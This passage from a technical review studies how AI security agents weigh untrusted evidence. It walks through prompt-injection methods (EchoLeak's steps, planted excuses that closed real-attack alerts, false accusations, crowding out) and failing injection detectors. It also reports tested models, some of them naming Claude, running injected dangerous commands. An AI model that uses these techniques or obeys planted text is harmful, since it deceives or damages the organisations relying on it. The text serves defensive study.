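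Addington supports the rule with a safety lemma. The lemma assumes that Agent-Lock always blocks disruptive actions against the organisation's most critical assets, and allows other disruptive actions only when the evidence has a trust score at or above the threshold. Under these assumptions, learning can never lead to a disruption of the most critical assets, and bad outcomes can only shrink the set of other disruptive actions that pass the trust check.

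Both parts are correct, but they prove less than they may appear to. The first part holds because a fixed rule blocks those actions whatever the trust score is, so it would hold even if the scores were random. The second part holds because a bad outcome lowers trust, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The proof doesn't cover good outcomes, which raise trust and, by the same reasoning, can add allowed actions but never remove them. In the worked example, the ninth good outcome allows every action that required this source's trust to reach 0.8.

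The gap matters for H2 because the lemma guarantees protection for a domain controller on the list of most critical assets, with or without learning, but a server that exchanges invoices may well not be on that list. If it isn't, its protection depends on a trust score that an attacker can raise. Addington's experiments do not measure how the scores change over a series of incidents.

One fix would be to let learning lower a source's level but never raise it above the level in the fixed table. Good outcomes could then restore lost trust, but the agent could never do more than the table alone would allow. However, a source whose level in the table is too low would stay there until a person changed it. An attacker could also cause bad outcomes until the system stops trusting a good log.

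### Reliability weighting in document retrieval

Similar methods are used in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones into a model's prompt before the model answers a question. The software usually ranks documents only by how closely they match the question, but several recent systems also take the source into account.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns each type of source a fixed reliability score for health questions: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, multiplies each one's similarity score by its reliability score, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The paper presents the reliability scores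 as assumptions about the health domain and does not claim they are optimal. Under this scheme, a text gets a lower weight if its publisher admits that it is AI-generated than if the publisher conceals where it came from.

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates a trust score for each document by spreading trust between related documents with the help of feedback. Its ranking score is α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity, where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust counts.

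In both formulas, high similarity can make up for low trust, and whoever plants a document can largely control its similarity. In the health table, user-generated text needs only 2.25 times the similarity of a government page to get the same score (0.90 ÷ 0.40). A planted page that repeats the likely question almost word for word might reach that level. With α at 0.5, a planted document with trust 0.2 and similarity 0.95 scores 0.575, ahead of a genuine one with trust 0.8 and similarity 0.3, which scores 0.55.

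Ranking by weighted relevance is tolerable when the system is choosing what to read, but a ranking always puts something first, even if every candidate is poor. An agent trying to isolate H2 needs a rule that can reject all the evidence it has found, so weighted relevance is a poor substitute for a minimum trust level.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that learns how reliable sources are from use. The system scores how important each sentence of a retrieved document was and combines these scores into an estimate for the document. User feedback on the answer then raises or lowers a running score for the source. In experiments, models occasionally answered without using the retrieved documents, so the system keeps both a usefulness score, which influences which sources it searches, and a reliability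 score, which influences the order of the documents it finds.

Agent-Lock's learning rule has the same problem of working out which source deserves credit. If the agent correctly blocks A because of the endpoint log but also cites the User-Agent, the good outcome is not evidence that the User-Agent was reliable. The blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, protects the stored scores from tampering, but misleading feedback would still produce misleading scores.

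### Corroboration

An untrusted claim can become useful if other evidence supports it. In a three-tier system, this support moves the claim from untrusted to corroborated. How strongly the evidence supports the claim is a question of probability.

Suppose that 5% of the machines an agent investigates are compromised. The agent can receive two kinds of report about a machine. Each kind appears for 90% of compromised machines and 9% of uncompromised ones, so it is ten times as likely if the machine is compromised. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, is simplest to apply with odds. The agent starts with the prior odds of compromise, which are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and multiplies them by ten for each independent report.

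- **One report:** the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29 ≈ 34%.
- **Two independent reports:** the odds become 100 to 19, a probability of 100/119 ≈ 84%.

Neither report is convincing alone, but together they are strong evidence. The second multiplication by ten is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that within each group of machines, compromised or uncompromised, one report doesn't make the other more likely.

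Now suppose an attacker plants both reports together for 30% of innocent machines and plants none for compromised ones. Out of 10,000 machines, 500 are compromised, and both reports arrive for 405 of them (500 × 0.9 × 0.9). Of the 9,500 innocent machines, 2,850 have two planted reports, and about 54 of the remaining 6,650 have two reports by chance (6,650 × 0.09 × 0.09). Both reports therefore arrive for 405 compromised machines and about 2,904 innocent ones, so when an agent sees both, the probability that the machine is compromised is 405/3,309 ≈ 12%.

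With the same attacker at work, the first report alone gives a probability of compromise of about 11.5%, and the second raises it only to 12.2%. Further planted reports can even lower the probability. If there were ten kinds of report and the attacker planted all ten together, seeing all ten would give a probability of only about 6%, because a real compromise would rarely trigger every one of them.

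An attacker doesn't have to be this active to do damage. The probability after two reports depends on the planting rate as follows:

| Share of innocent machines with two planted reports | Probability of compromise after two reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 30% | 12% |

Defenders rarely know this rate, and it can change as soon as an attacker learns that two reports are enough to justify an action.

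An agent can learn much more from a record outside the attacker's control. Suppose the agent has the two reports, with a planting rate of 30%, and then queries such a record, an endpoint log. If the log shows suspicious activity, which is again ten times as likely on a compromised machine, the probability of compromise rises from 12% to 58%. If the log is clean, the probability falls to about 1.5%. H2's endpoint log shows only the usual invoicing software, so this query is more informative than any number of further emails, provided the sensor was working.

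Under the NATO standard, a report gets the top rating of 1 only if it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information. If the rater cannot guarantee that it is independent, the best it can get is a 2. But two different sources may both be open to the same attacker, as the phishing email and a public threat feed are. Samet also questioned the top rating, asking what it would mean if a few sources confirmed each other by reporting the same highly improbable item.

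Software should therefore raise a claim to corroborated only after establishing that nobody who could have written the first report could also have written the second or caused the event it records. This rules out the public feed, any ticket that another agent based on the same email, and even an authentic proxy record if the attacker's program made the connection. The second source also has to support the same claim. The proxy record shows only that H2 contacted B, so the claim that B distributes malware stays untrusted.

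## How injected emails and log entries mislead an agent

In the example incident, the attacker writes the email. Once the downloaded program runs on H1, the attacker also chooses the program's command line and the User-Agent in its requests. An agent that trusts this text as much as the company's own records can make four kinds of mistakes.

| Effect | What the attacker does | Resulting mistake |
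|---|---|---|
| Command | Adds a line to the email ordering whoever handles it to close the case | The agent obeys and stops investigating H1 |
| Excuse | Names the downloaded program as if it were an approved support tool | The agent decides that H1's activity is harmless |
| False accusation | Adds the notice about B and H2 | The agent blocks B or isolates H2, and so does the damage itself |
| Crowding out | Makes H1 send hundreds of harmless requests after it contacts A | The agent never sees the request to A, or can't reach a conclusion |

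An injected command works only if the model obeys it, but an excuse or a false accusation is planted evidence, which the model only has to believe. So even a model that never follows instructions in a log could leave H1 connected because of an excuse, and isolate H2 because of a false accusation. Crowding out real evidence may not require any false text.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, gives a similar list, grouped by outcome: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls directed by the attacker. Grouping attacks by how they work is more useful for choosing a defence, because a command and an excuse can both suppress a detection, but a defence against commands may do nothing about excuses.

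### Commands in log entries

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tests a simple analyst: gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads one log at a time and has no tools. It has to label the log, summarise it or recommend a response. The experiment adds one of four classes of text to an attacker-controlled field of each malicious log:

- **Direct override:** an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions and call the log harmless.
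- **Persona hijack:** a claim to be a security administrator who has already approved the entry.
- **Context manipulation:** an imitation of the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- **Obfuscated payload:** an order that looks like encoded data.

There are also four defences. The first is a plain prompt, which serves as the baseline. The second wraps every field in tags and warns the model that field values are untrusted data. The third adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases. The fourth keeps the tags and warning but restricts the output to a few fixed answers.

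Each of the 48 combinations includes 120 malicious logs. The table shows how often the injected text succeeded, first with the plain prompt and then with the tags and warning.

| Class | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 5% | 9% → 4% |
| Persona hijack | 68% → 15% | 49% → 44% | 34% → 11% |
| Context manipulation | 17% → 17% | 96% → 75% | 39% → 37% |
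| Obfuscated payload | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The zeros in the last row also serve as a rough control. They suggest that the model recognised these attacks when the added text didn't affect it, so the added text probably caused the failures in the other rows, rather than poor detection.

Direct overrides never changed a label under any defence, but they affected up to 15% of summaries. The paper's simulated analyst, based on older published results, predicted a 92% success rate for direct overrides on labelling with a plain prompt. The classes that worked better included a claim, either that somebody has approved the entry (persona hijack) or that a verdict already exists (context manipulation).

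Warning the model about untrusted data helped a lot against the persona hijack in labelling but hardly at all in summarising. Restricting the output to fixed answers also has a weakness, because the model still reads the false claim before choosing an answer. With that restriction, the persona hijack succeeded in 33% of labelling cases, compared with 15% for tags and a warning alone. Across all classes and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with restricted output.

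The summarising results matter most for an agent that shortens its own history during a long case. When context manipulation succeeded, the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The model almost never wrote that the log was benign, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. If an agent replaced the original log with such a summary, it might not look at the attack again.

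These results come from one model and synthetic logs. *LogJack* tests eight models, giving them tools to investigate and repair cloud systems. It places 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls in real Amazon cloud resources, such as application logs, error reports and software build output. Each model faced every attack five times, for 160 trials per model. The test harness intercepted the models' commands, so none ran.

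The main measure is how often a model's first dangerous command matched the injected one exactly. When the prompt said the model could investigate and fix problems, the results were:

| Model | Trials in which it issued the injected command |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
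| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |

Adding an instruction not to carry out any fixes reduced this to 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. That is a good rule for an assistant that only writes reports, but an incident-response agent sometimes has to make fixes.

Obvious commands were again easier to resist. GPT-4o refused a command with an explicit override marker in all five trials, but issued a different command in all five when the log presented it as the fix from a company procedure. To justify a command that expanded an account's permissions, Devstral 2 pointed out that the log documented the solution. It is hard to say whether the model was obeying a command or believing a false statement about how to fix an error.

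Llama also issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless controls, some of which recorded completed repairs, so a model that treats every command in a log as a task is dangerous even without an attacker.

*LogJack* also tested products that scan text for injected instructions. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one but raised a false alarm on a control. Amazon's product did not inspect tool results. The detectors did flag the same injected text without the surrounding log. According to the paper, timestamps, service names and error messages make the text look like ordinary operational material.

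Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from doing something dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and issued the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the injection in 115 of 160 trials and still issued dangerous commands in 31, but never the injected one. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed it in 128 and issued dangerous commands in 25, including the injected command in about 14. *LogJack* attributes the models' other dangerous commands to the influence of the injected text. That is plausible for Sonnet, which issued no dangerous commands in the control trials. Opus issued them in 18% of control trials, so it might have issued some of its other dangerous commands without any attack.

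The numbers depend on hand-written attacks, a simple pattern-matching test for dangerous commands, and tools that would accept any command. But the way the attacks enter the log is realistic. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read its own logs to solve problems, copied parts of outside web requests into those logs word for word. In a controlled test, the agent noticed the injected text and raised an alert. OpenClaw's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

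### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs showed that one email could make a widely used commercial assistant leak company data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of how the attack worked:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the message through because it addressed the employee and never mentioned an AI.
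2. The email repeated its instructions under headings about many everyday topics, such as leave and staff training. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, its search was likely to retrieve the email.
3. The instructions told the reader to put the most sensitive information available into a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot did so.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. The employee's browser tried to load the address as an image, and a permitted Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker.

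The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it showed. An employee checking those sources would have had no sign that a stranger had influenced the answer.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call the flaw the first real-world exploit of its kind, but this refers to a working demonstration against a real product, not a known theft.

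EchoLeak depended on a command, but a filter that looks for text addressed to an AI is unlikely to catch it because the command is worded as a request to the email's recipient. Ordinary business email contains many such requests, and an assistant working for the recipient has good reason to consider them. The phishing email in the example incident could likewise ask the security team to close the case.

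*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, an attack in which hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, when connected to a Gmail account, search the inbox and send private data to an attacker. The research service itself sends the data, so the theft might not appear in the user's browser or in the company's endpoint logs. An incident-response agent that found nothing in those logs could wrongly conclude that no data had been stolen.

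### Excuses that a model believes

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker can try different texts and see which ones work. The experiments use a simulated company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. By default it has 200 people with 343 devices, 23 services on 166 machines, and 35 log sources that produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale adds 26 types of attack and records which events belong to each. The simulation also includes innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

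Ordinary software first looks for suspicious signals and combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, machine or service. A new signal with weight w changes the risk r as follows:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The weight is s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires each day. Signals from rules that fire often therefore count for less. For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires twice a day has a weight of 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67. Two such signals in quick succession give a risk of about 0.89, and a third raises it to 0.96. The risk then halves every six hours. The software raises an alert at a risk of 0.7 if two signals support it or one has a weight of at least 0.5.

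A language model then triages the alert, deciding whether a human analyst should see it. It reads up to 25 events behind the alert, along with facts such as a person's role and usual working hours. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. The model is prompted to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction.

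Canale first measured how well this works in a simulated two-day period. The software detected 39 of 73 attacks before the model saw anything. The models then cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, and 3.3 with the larger Gemini 4. But they also closed many alerts about real attacks:

| Triage model | Attack alerts it closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
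|---|---|---|
| flash-lite | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| flash-lite with a confidence rule | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

The last column matters most because an attack can trigger several alerts, and an analyst may still find it if one of them stays open. The confidence rule allows the model to close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk is below 0.9. In the worked example, the model could close the alert after two signals but not after three. With flash-lite, the rule kept six attacks from being missed but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

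The models seem to have made most of these mistakes without being misled by injected text. The simulation placed instruction-like strings in a tenth of the fields an attacker could write, but a separate test showed that such strings had almost no effect. Every event the models cited was in the alert, but they drew the wrong conclusion from those events.

The separate test ran the same simulation with and without fixed strings, such as a fake tool call or an order to mark the activity as harmless. Even with a string in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed only one attack because of the text, and it kept three others open that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and treated some attacks as more suspicious. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway, so flash-lite's one closure may have been chance.

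Canale then used a second model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real attacker could control, such as a program's file path, its command line or the reason given for using emergency access. After each attempt, it received only the triage model's verdict and then tried again. Canale ran this test on attacks that had such a field and that the triage model had not already closed on its own.

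| | flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Attacks left for the attacker to target | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight tries | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed with the confidence rule | 30% within eight tries | 8% within four tries |

Counting the attacks it closed by itself, flash-lite missed 34 of 46, or 74%. Gemini 4 did much better, but it faced only four tries, so the fair comparison is its 17% with flash-lite's 37%. Gemini 4's test also stopped at 28 attacks when the budget ran out.

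The successful texts were plausible explanations of the activity rather than commands: a file name that described an approved debugging session, a command line that looked like a routine health check, or a justification with a ticket number. Canale concludes that "'Treat every field as data' does not stop content that is data". The model can follow that instruction perfectly and still be deceived, because it has to use the data to reach a verdict.

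Believing such explanations is often reasonable. Suppose 57% of alerts involve a real attack, as in Canale's two-day run, and a ticket number appears in 40% of innocent alerts but only 2% of attacks. A ticket number should then lower the probability of an attack from 57% to about 6%. But if attackers learn this and add one to 40% of their attacks, a ticket number no longer distinguishes attacks from innocent alerts, and the probability stays at 57%. A model that still relies on the old pattern will estimate about 6%. It can't detect the change from the text, because an attacker can copy a genuine ticket number exactly.

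Checking the claim against a record the attacker can't write is a better solution than making the model more suspicious, because a more suspicious model would also reject honest explanations and bring back the false alarms that triage is supposed to remove. In one of Canale's attack types, someone uses emergency access when no incident is open. Both models accepted a false justification for this, which the company's incident records would have exposed. Trusted context also helped in the original triage test. When Canale removed the information about people's roles, teams and working hours, the share of all attacks that reached analysts through flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%.

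The attacker in this experiment had a major advantage because it saw every verdict. A real attacker would usually have to guess the verdict from whether the defenders reacted. Repeated attempts would also be risky, because each model classified the activity as malicious in more than 80% of the attempts against it. However, an attacker could practise privately on a publicly available model, and some of the texts do seem to work on other models. Canale replayed them against a small model trained on labelled alerts. That model closed 28% of the cases without added text, 28% with the fixed strings, and 36–40% with texts written to deceive the two Gemini models.

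The exact percentages are uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 75% for the 15 of 27 attacks that succeeded against flash-lite, and from about 5% to 37% for the 4 of 24 that succeeded against Gemini 4. These results come from one author's simulation, which had unusually complete logs and far more attacks than a real company of that size would face. Both triage models came from Google, and the attacker was also flash-lite, so a more capable attacker might do better. Canale's complete system, which limits what the model may decide, resisted this attacker better than triage alone. The finding that excuses work better than orders is better supported than the percentages, because *Poisoning the Watchtower* and *LogJack* show a similar pattern with other models and methods.

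### False accusations

Canale's attacker tried only to make activity look innocent. Pasquini and colleagues studied an attack on agents that diagnose and repair software. The attacker plants telemetry with a plausible but false explanation for an error, so that the agent tries to fix something that wasn't broken. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* gives the example of an agent that replaces an installed software package with an older, vulnerable version. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the package, because the agent already has it.

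The false notice about H2 works the same way. If it succeeds, the logs will correctly show that the company's own security system disconnected the machine.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes user-supplied text from telemetry before the agent reads it. RSAC, whose research laboratory employs four of the six authors, gives three reasons why this works. The software's own part of the telemetry is fixed in advance, so attackers can't control it. The telemetry's regular structure makes the untrusted parts easy to find. The agent doesn't need those parts to do its job. In RSAC's tests, agents performed almost identically with and without the defence, and every attack on the protected agents failed.

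The third reason is much weaker in incident response. An agent repairing a web server can often manage without knowing exactly what a visitor typed, but an agent investigating H1 needs to know that H1 contacted A. A's name appears in a URL that the attacker wrote, so removing everything an attacker could have chosen would remove the domain that the agent has to block. It would also leave the email almost empty, and the email has no fixed template to make the untrusted parts easy to find.

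A more limited version could still help. The software could show the agent the domain of a completed connection but remove the rest of the URL and the User-Agent. The agent would lose some clues about the attacker's tools, but it would never see a sentence hidden in those fields. Genuine events that an attacker causes would still reach the agent, because they contain no false text to remove.

Agents that can isolate targets also act against innocent ones when nobody is trying to frame them. Canale simulated a policy that isolates a person, machine or service as soon as the model outputs "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against innocent activity that looked suspicious, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this only to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14. The policy contained attacks in a median of 8.9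 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a human reviewed every alert, but it contained only 17 attacks, while the human reviewers contained 32.

An attacker might also exploit a model's suspicion of injected commands. Most of the injected texts that failed in Canale's experiment led the model to call the activity malicious. If an attacker could get a clumsy command into a log entry about H2, for instance by typing it as the user name in a failed login, the model might blame H2 for it. Canale did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with any rule that treats injected text as proof of compromise. Such text shows that somebody attempted an attack, but the machine named in the entry may not be under the attacker's control.

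### Crowding out good evidence

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without writing anything false if the agent can see only part of the record. Canale's triage model received only the last 25 events behind an alert. In the two-day run, 65 alerts involved a real attack, but for six of them the model received no events from the attack. Nobody was deliberately exploiting the limit. In the example incident, the attacker's program could exploit it by contacting A and then making 25 ordinary requests, which would push the contact with A out of view.

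Large amounts of genuine activity can also weaken a signal before it reaches the model. Canale's software gives less weight to rules that fire often, and one such rule flags programs that nobody in the company has run before. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the software's detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An intruder who could trigger the same rule on many machines might get the same result, although this would leave other traces.

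An attacker can compete for space in the prompt of a system that retrieves documents. EchoLeak's long email covered many topics, which gave it a better chance of appearing alongside the genuine documents. Alam describes contradictory observations that take up the agent's time instead.

Giving the agent tools to search for more evidence seems to help slightly. In Canale's two-day run, a version of Gemini 4 that could look up other events and background information left 9 of the 39 detected attacks without an alert, compared with 12 for the version that read a fixed selection. The searching version also let through 9.3 false alarms a day instead of 3.3. The agent still has to think of looking for the missing record, and if it sees 25 ordinary requests from H1, it may have no reason to search further back. Checking the trust level of each request won't help, because the proxy recorded all of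 them correctly.

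## Whether models respect trust labels in their prompts

The simplest way to use trust tiers is to write them into the prompt. The harness puts "Trust tier: untrusted" above the phishing email and "Trust tier: verified" above the proxy's timestamps. Under the standing instructions, only verified evidence may justify isolating a machine. This takes little programming, and the agent can still follow up leads in the email. But the model still decides, so the labels protect H2 only if the model gives them enough weight.

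When text is labeled untrusted, the model should not obey it and should not believe it without other support. Planted evidence tests only the second requirement. Canale's cover stories, for instance, worked on models that had been told to treat every field as data.

### Developers' rules for tool results

Most work on this problem concerns which instructions a model obeys. An operating system gives its own core more privileges than ordinary programs, but language models in 2024 treated every instruction as if it came from the core, according to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024). The paper proposed giving each instruction a level of privilege and having the model follow the more privileged one when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels, reports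 that the original version had three and that Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts.

GPT-3.5 is outdated, but the method has spread. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how providers deliberately train models to prioritise instructions by role. Ordinary training conversations have a similar effect because their replies almost always follow the system message.

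A hierarchy of instructions doesn't help with the false notice about H2, because the notice contains no instruction to rank.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool messages, attachments and quoted text no authority by default. The model should treat instructions in them as information. A user can delegate authority to these sources, sometimes without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's instructions file. The model therefore has to consider where an instruction came from. OpenAI ranks an instructions file in the current directory above a text file in a downloads folder, and tells the model not to trust a random web page at all. This ranking resembles a set of trust tiers, but its purpose is to decide which instructions to follow.

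These details come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has since added principles for teenage users, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes the ranking of instructions as the core of the document.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule for Claude models. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the instructions are there but not follow them directly. The rule also covers reports that one copy of Claude receives from another copy working under it, and would apply similarly to a ticket from the mail-sorting agent.

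Anthropic separately addresses what Claude should believe. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This takes judgment rather than an absolute rule, because an agent loses little by ignoring all instructions in logs but couldn't investigate anything if it also disbelieved all the information in them. Neither company's rules on tool content specify how much evidence an agent needs before it disconnects a machine.

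One of OpenAI's examples does test whether a model believes what it reads. A spam filter is given a comment that promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a claim, addressed to any language model reading it, that the comment is "definitely not spam". The correct output is to classify it as spam. This case is easy because the advertisement contradicts the claim, whereas the notice about H2 looks just like a genuine warning.

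Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the specification, so experiments are needed to determine whether models actually discount untrusted statements.

### Changing only the label

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how much a source label affects an agent's next action. Each of their 450 tasks asks a model to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They wrote 250 of the tasks, adapted 100 from simulated retail and airline cases, and took 100 from a collection of function-calling problems. Each task includes eight pieces of information, such as the user's request, a lookup result, an old memory or a note from outside.

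The researchers decided separately which information was allowed to determine the choice of tool and the value of each of two arguments. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. An outdated address for Alice doesn't affect the choice of the email tool, but it conflicts with the correct address for the recipient argument. Similarly, in the example incident, the logs may fully justify using the isolation tool, while the false notice affects only which machine the agent names. The agent would then be right to isolate a machine, but it would choose H2 instead of H1.

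In the main test, the prompt contained everything needed for the right choice and no unauthorised alternatives. The researchers then added one statement that either supported the right choice or proposed a different one. For example, when the right tool was the one for exchanging items, the competing statement was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". Each statement appeared twice, once with a marker labelling its source trusted and current, and once with a marker labelling it untrusted and external. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a policy that external notes could not authorise an action.

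They measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the right token has probability q, the odds in its favour are q to 1 − q, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The score adds up the logarithms of these odds over all the tokens in the right answer:

score = Σ [log q − log(1 − q)]

With natural logarithms and a one-token answer, a fall of 1.10 in the score divides the answer's odds by about 3, and a fall of 2.08 divides them by about 8. The effect on the final choice depends on the answer's starting probability. Dividing the odds by 3 lowers a probability of 99% to 97%, which doesn't change the choice, but it lowers a probability of 60% to 33%, and the model may then choose something else.

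The table shows how much each added statement changed the score for the right answer.

| Model | Trusted competing statement | Untrusted competing statement | Untrusted supporting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −2.03 | −1.43 | +1.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.56 | −1.03 | +0.28 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | −1.59 | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.14 | −1.24 | −1.18 |
| Average | −2.08 | −1.10 | −0.05 |

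A trusted statement can legitimately lower support for the original answer, because it may be newer information. Under the policy, an untrusted statement should have had no effect, but on average it had about half the effect of a trusted one, so the label reduced the statement's influence without eliminating it.

The last column suggests that belief may not explain all of this effect. An untrusted statement that agreed with the right answer lowered Llama's score almost as much as one that disagreed, so some of the fall may come from just adding a suspicious-looking line to the prompt. Qwen3-4B's results look much more like belief, because its score rose when an untrusted statement supported the right answer and fell when one opposed it. This comparison is rough, since the supporting and competing statements were worded differently.

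The researchers also took a competing statement already in the task, changed only its trust marker, and measured how much the statement mattered. A trusted marker made it matter more in all four models they tested, by an average of 1.15 on the same scale.

Large changes in the score only sometimes changed what a model did. Across five models (the four above and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), switching the marker changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. These are not error rates, because a model that ignored labels would get 0% on both, and one that followed them perfectly might often change its action when a competing statement became trusted.

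When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong, so the label helped overall. But an untrusted statement should have no effect on the answers, and adding one that competed still raised the models' error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%.

### How much a written policy helps

Liao and colleagues repeated the test without the policy about which sources could authorise an action. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly after seeing an untrusted competing statement.

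| Model | Errors without the policy | Errors with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| All five | 14.9% | 9.5% |

A designer using Mistral could conclude that a written policy almost solves the problem, while one using DeepSeek would see no benefit. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A company would have to test the policy on its own model, and probably retest it after each update.

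The policy also had the unintended effect of reducing errors after trusted competing statements, from 15.9% to 12.2%. The marker changed the action about as often with the policy (5.4% of cases) as without it (5.1%). Much of the benefit seems to come from the models sticking more firmly to the original answer, whatever the source of the new statement. That would protect H2 from the false notice, but it could also make an agent slower to accept a genuine record that contradicts its first theory.

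Describing the source in ordinary words may work better than a standard marker. In a less tightly controlled test, researchers added a competing item either in its original form, such as an old memory or another customer's record, or rewritten as trusted and current. The original form lowered the score for the right answer by 0.23, compared with 7.79 for the rewritten form. This shows that models can almost ignore an unauthorised alternative when they also have good evidence for the right answer. It doesn't prove that ordinary descriptions work better, because this test differs from the more tightly controlled one in more than wording.

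### When the trusted record is missing

An outdated record may visibly affect an agent's choice only when the valid record is missing. In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, while an old stored preference is for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two when it had both records. It chose four when it had only the old preference, and two again when it had neither.

Liao and colleagues tested four models. For each piece of valid evidence, they compared the complete prompt with one that lacked that piece and one that also lacked all unauthorised alternatives. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the complete prompt, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again when the unauthorised alternatives were also removed. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% between models.

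This number counts only the cases in which unauthorised information did harm. With a minimal prompt and one piece of valid information missing, Qwen3-4B was wrong 27.4% of the time when the unauthorised information was present and 27.3% when it was absent. Removing it must therefore have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The harmful cases still matter most for security, because an attacker writes the competing statement on purpose.

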